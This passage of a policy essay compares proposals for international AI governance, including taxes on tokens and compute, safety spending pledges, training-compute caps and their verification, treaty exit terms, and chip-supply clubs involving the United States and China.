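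Rivalry between the leading AI powers is a deeper problem. The countries with nuclear weapons all wanted to stop others from getting them, so they had reason to support international inspections. The United States and China mainly worry about each other, and each might use inspectors to learn the other's technical secrets. Having each government inspect its own companies reduces this risk, but then each has to trust the other's reports. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid the rules by moving a project into its armed forces.

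### A top-up rule for unsafe developers

Under the global minimum tax, if a company's home country taxes it below the minimum rate, other countries can collect the difference. A similar rule for AI might let countries charge developers for safety work they skip. Suppose it costs a developer €100 million to test and secure a new model properly, and its home government doesn't require it to. Any member country where the developer does business could charge it €100 million, minus whatever the developer had spent on approved safety work. The developer would save nothing by moving to a country with weak rules, and that country would have less reason to keep them weak.

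The tax rule works because money is interchangeable. If one government fails to collect €10 million and another collects it instead, the company has paid the right amount. Charging an AI developer €100 million would remove the financial reward for skipping safety tests, but the developer's model would still be untested.

Members could therefore demand the tests themselves before allowing a model onto their markets. Trager and colleagues mention inspecting foreign companies as an option, but warn that inspections would be controversial and could make the organization's own certificates less valuable. Market access also matters only to developers that want to sell abroad, so a company that kept its best model for internal research or built it for its own government could ignore the rule.

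Research on climate policy suggests that the penalty for weak rules should exceed the advantage they give. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Lashkaripour, 2025) uses a model of world trade in which carbon border taxes achieved only 3.4 per cent of what an ideal global carbon price would, while a climate club that used border taxes to punish non-members achieved between 33 and 68 per cent. An AI club might likewise achieve more by excluding unsafe developers than by charging them what they saved through weak rules.

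### Could countries tax AI together?

Governments get much of their revenue from taxes on wages, so they could lose a lot if AI replaced many workers. The profits might also go to a few companies that most countries can't tax. Human Rights Watch's *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights* (2026) blames this limit on the physical-presence rule in tax treaties, which the stalled plan for digital companies would have relaxed.

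Anthropic and OpenAI have both suggested higher taxes on companies that benefit from AI, but few proposals specify what to tax. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reported in May that nobody had introduced an AI tax bill in Congress.

The most detailed proposal is a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose charging developers a percentage of what their customers pay for tokens. The money would go to the country where the customer is, so developers could not avoid the tax by moving their data centres. At 10 per cent, a $1,000 bill would bring that country $100. The cloud companies that run the models would check the developers' token counts and, if they could not get a reliable count, apply a standard charge for that type of model.

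Auditors can't yet do these checks reliably without access to a model's inner workings. A company that runs a freely available model on its own computers would also escape the tax unless governments found a way to monitor it. Supporters disagree about who should pay. Irwin and colleagues would exempt business customers, whereas Tom Steyer, while running for governor of California, proposed taxing large-scale corporate use and exempting consumers.

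A tax on compute would be easier to audit, but it would raise less money as software became more efficient. A developer that produced the same text with half the computation would pay half the tax. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* objects that such a tax would make many productive uses of computing more expensive, and quotes researchers who compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. In response to similar worries about token taxes, Irwin and colleagues suggest that governments introduce them only once AI profits become very large.

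About 170 countries already have a value-added tax, and some economists propose extending it to more digital services. This seems the most practical option, since each country can do it alone.

Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* instead proposes building on the global minimum tax by raising the rate for the largest and most profitable companies to perhaps 25 per cent. The trust, a non-profit that works on AI's economic effects, roughly estimates that this would raise at least an extra $400 billion a year.

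The American exemption would greatly reduce that amount. Suppose a US company earns $10 billion at home, taxed at 21 per cent, and $1 billion in Ireland, taxed at 15 per cent. A universal 25 per cent minimum would add $400 million to its American tax bill and $100 million to its Irish one. With the exemption, it would owe only the extra $100 million, and only if Ireland raised its own top-up tax.

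Irwin and colleagues expect the United States and China to oppose token taxes too, and suggest that a coalition such as the EU could withstand their pressure better than a single country could. But a much larger coalition accepted the American exemption from the minimum tax, which is a discouraging precedent.

Most of these taxes are meant to share out AI's profits, not to make AI safer. IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI* suggests that an AI tax could also pay for safety research or encourage safer models. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes permits for using compute, which developers could trade as European companies trade carbon permits. Riskier projects would need more permits. If a permit cost $1 million, a training run might need $50 million worth of permits with independent safety tests and $100 million worth without them.

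Permit trading suits carbon because only total emissions matter. The danger from AI may depend more on the size of the largest single training run, and trading would let one developer buy enough permits for a very large run. A permit system for AI would therefore also need a limit on the size of each run.

### A pledge to spend a fixed share on safety

In 2023 a group of leading researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Governments could turn this into a shared target, like NATO's for defence spending. The target would be fairly easy to negotiate, because it wouldn't require inspecting secret projects and each country would benefit from the research that others published.

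It would also be easy to meet by relabelling. Suppose a developer with a research budget of $10 billion promises to spend 10 per cent of it on safety, and already does the following work:

| Existing work | Cost | Is it safety research? |
|---|---|---|
| Studying whether models deceive people | $200 million | Yes |
| Training models to follow instructions | $500 million | Partly, but it also makes them more useful to customers |
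| Protecting models from theft | $300 million | Partly, but the company would do it anyway |

On a narrow definition, the developer spends 2 per cent on safety. If it counts all three kinds of work, it can report 10 per cent without spending more. NATO's category for related investment has the same weakness, and company budgets are usually much less public than defence budgets.

The wording of the target matters too. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI over the next four years. If a company's compute triples every year, 20 per cent of its original stock is less than 1 per cent of what it has three years later. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this research.

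Research spending pledges would be easier to check with outside auditors and a common definition of what counts. Members could also pay the money into a joint research fund, much as rich countries pay into a shared fund under the ozone treaty. They could not then meet the pledge by relabelling existing work, because the money would have to leave the company or government that had pledged it. But a developer that pledged 10 per cent of its budget could pay in full and spend the other 90 per cent on racing its competitors, so a spending pledge can't replace limits on what developers build.

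### Limits on training compute

Developers need thousands of specialized chips to train a frontier model, which makes large training runs easier to find than most other AI research. Researchers measure a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), an early draft treaty, would have restricted runs above 10²¹ FLOP. Later proposals have set thresholds as high as 10²⁵ FLOP, 10,000 times as much.

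The main choice is whether to ban large training runs or allow them under supervision, and two proposals illustrate it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a ban that could last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a conditional treaty that would allow large runs if they passed safety checks.

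| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP, and allowed between 10²² and 10²⁴ only with approval and monitoring | Allowed above a threshold if audits find no unacceptable risk |
| Who can change the threshold | The member governments, led by the United States and China | A network of national AI safety institutes |
| Research on more capable AI | Banned if it advances towards superintelligence | Not banned |
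| Response to a dangerous project | Sanctions, then stronger measures to disrupt it | The country responsible must pause it |

The ban would have serious drawbacks. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which would have put it over the limit. Existing models could stay in use, but developers could not train larger successors. Scher and colleagues accept that people would lose some of AI's benefits and that the United States would give up its lead. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify these losses.

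The conditional treaty would give up fewer benefits but depends on tests that don't yet work well enough. Britain's AI Security Institute has said its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Auditors would therefore have only weak evidence when deciding whether to stop a project worth billions, and would probably be under strong pressure from the developer's home government. Scholefield and colleagues would add audits of developers' security and management. Other dangerous industries already use such audits, but they can't show what a new model will do.

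### What could inspectors verify?

Scholefield and colleagues distinguish four ways to check compliance. The table lists them from the most feasible to the least.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and financial records | Large purchases of chips | Smuggled chips, or chips made at home |
| Satellites and energy monitoring | Large data centres | What the chips are computing |
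| Inspections on site | Undeclared chips and training runs | Sites that nobody knows about |
| Devices built into chips | A chip's location, and perhaps what it is doing | Older chips without the devices |

Scher and colleagues would use all four. Members would first have to find the chips that already exist, because neither the United States nor China would trust the other to declare them all. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half its top speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, 16 would take about a week to reach the amount of computation that requires approval and about two years to reach the amount that is banned.

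Inspectors would then have to determine whether chips were training a new model or running an old one. For now, this would probably require regular physical access, which could expose commercial and military secrets.

A ban on AI research would be much harder to enforce than rules on large data centres, which governments could plausibly detect even if they were secret. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But a researcher can develop an idea on paper or test it on a few chips, so it is doubtful that governments could detect a small secret team.

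Critics also worry that governments would abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestricted race could give perhaps one to ten people control of superintelligence, which would concentrate power much more than the tracking would.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by two-thirds each year. The table shows what happens if this trend continues.

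| Years after the limit takes effect | Compute to match a model that first needed 10²⁵ FLOP | Limit needed to keep the same ceiling on capability | Unmonitored H100s that would pose the same risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |

A model ten times over the limit would become legal to reproduce soon after the second year. By the third year, one chip would pose as much risk as 16 did at the start, and inspectors can't watch every chip in the world. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

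Scher and colleagues want to restrict research to slow the erosion of the limit. Scholefield and colleagues would instead let safety institutes revise the threshold, and they mention a suggestion that this happen as often as every couple of months. Members of the ozone treaty can tighten its schedule by a two-thirds vote, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries outvote it on AI.

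### When would the limits end?

Governments may hesitate to accept a limit on a valuable technology if they don't know when it will end. Finke looked for guidance in earlier agreements, including nuclear, ozone and climate treaties, but none of them set out conditions for ending the treaty. They mostly dealt with members that wanted to leave early, with notice periods ranging from three months for New START and the Biological Weapons Convention to two years for the Washington Naval Treaty.

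He considers several conditions for relaxing an AI limit. Members could wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause one deliberately. A good record with today's systems would also be weak evidence that more powerful ones are safe. A panel of experts could decide, but governments might disagree with its judgement. A fixed end date would be simple, but developers could spend the final months preparing to race.

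Finke recommends a five-year agreement. The limit would apply from the start, while a new organization worked out what would make further development safe enough. Governments would then have to agree on its proposed conditions. Otherwise, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

A member could leave sooner, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened it. Finke chose this period because a country outside the agreement that bought enough chips to catch up would still have to build a data centre, and no one had built one for frontier AI in less than about four months. He would leave out the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

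A four-month notice period offers less protection if the country leaving already has the chips. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, existing data centres would remain, so a member could give notice, prepare in secret and start a banned training run on the day it left. The other members would have the same four months to prepare, which would protect them from falling behind but would not prevent a new race.

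The five-year term also has problems. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling to a third each year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would by the end of the term allow models as capable as those that first took about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly ten times the estimated figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Extending the limit would also require agreement, so a country that expected to win a race could end it by refusing. Making the limit continue unless members agreed to lift it would prevent this, but fewer governments might sign.

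### A club of US allies, without and then with China

If the United States formed a chip club with its European allies, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, the members would control most of the supply chain for advanced chips. A country such as India would lose access to the best chips by staying out, and the safety rules would place little burden on it because few of its companies train frontier models. The club could therefore attract many members quite quickly. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, also note that small clubs can often act faster because their members already agree on a lot.

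The threat would have much less effect on China, because the United States already restricts Chinese access to advanced chips. The club could offer to lift the restrictions if China joined, but the United States would be reluctant to strengthen its main rival.

The safety rules could make the members lose their lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A six-month lead would last two years if the rules slowed the members' progress by a quarter, and one year if they slowed it by half. These figures assume that China continues at the same speed, although its developers might slow down once they had fewer American advances to learn from.

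Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and keep them from adversaries. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that the risks he describes would not stop at the coalition's borders. A biological weapon designed with AI could kill people in any country, whether or not it was a member. Trager and colleagues see a small club as a possible first step towards a larger one. That is reasonable for countries that need the club's chips, but it doesn't explain why China would join later. The article *AI regulation* more pessimistically forecasts fragmented rules with only occasional bursts of cooperation.

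If China joined as a founding member, the club would cover nearly all frontier AI. Scher and colleagues think that even without worldwide enforcement, another country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The two powers could also withhold chips from almost anyone else, so smaller countries would have a strong reason to accept the rules.

The United States and China could not threaten each other with exclusion, because the club would depend on both. If either secretly trained a banned model, the other's main response would be to resume its own training. Their agreement would therefore work much like a nuclear arms treaty. It would hold only if each country feared an AI race more than it valued winning one, and could detect cheating before the other gained a decisive lead.

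### Who could penalize the United States?

Other countries can put pressure on American companies more easily than on the American government. Suppose a company earns 30 per cent of its revenue in countries with strict safety rules, and following those rules everywhere would cost it 10 per cent of its revenue. It would do better to comply than to leave those markets. Large American technology companies adopted European privacy rules for a similar reason. But this pressure works only for products that a company wants to sell abroad, and the American government could respond with tariffs, as it threatened to do over digital taxes.

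The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory withhold the chipmaking machines and chips that American developers need, but Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, and the Dutch company ASML relies on American parts for its most advanced machines.

The minimum tax gives other countries a little more influence. Bloomberg Government's *US' Global Minimum Tax Carveout Is an Illusion of Sovereignty* explains that the American exemption lasts only while the other participants judge that there is no material risk that US companies' domestic tax rate will fall below 15 per cent. Those countries could threaten to withdraw the exemption, but they granted it under threat of retaliation and would probably face the same threat again.

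China has more leverage. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electronics and weapons. Within weeks, it suspended them in a deal in which the United States also suspended a recent expansion of its own export restrictions. China could use the same threat to enforce an AI agreement that both countries had joined. Forcing the United States to join one would be much harder, because American leaders would suspect that China only wanted time to catch up.
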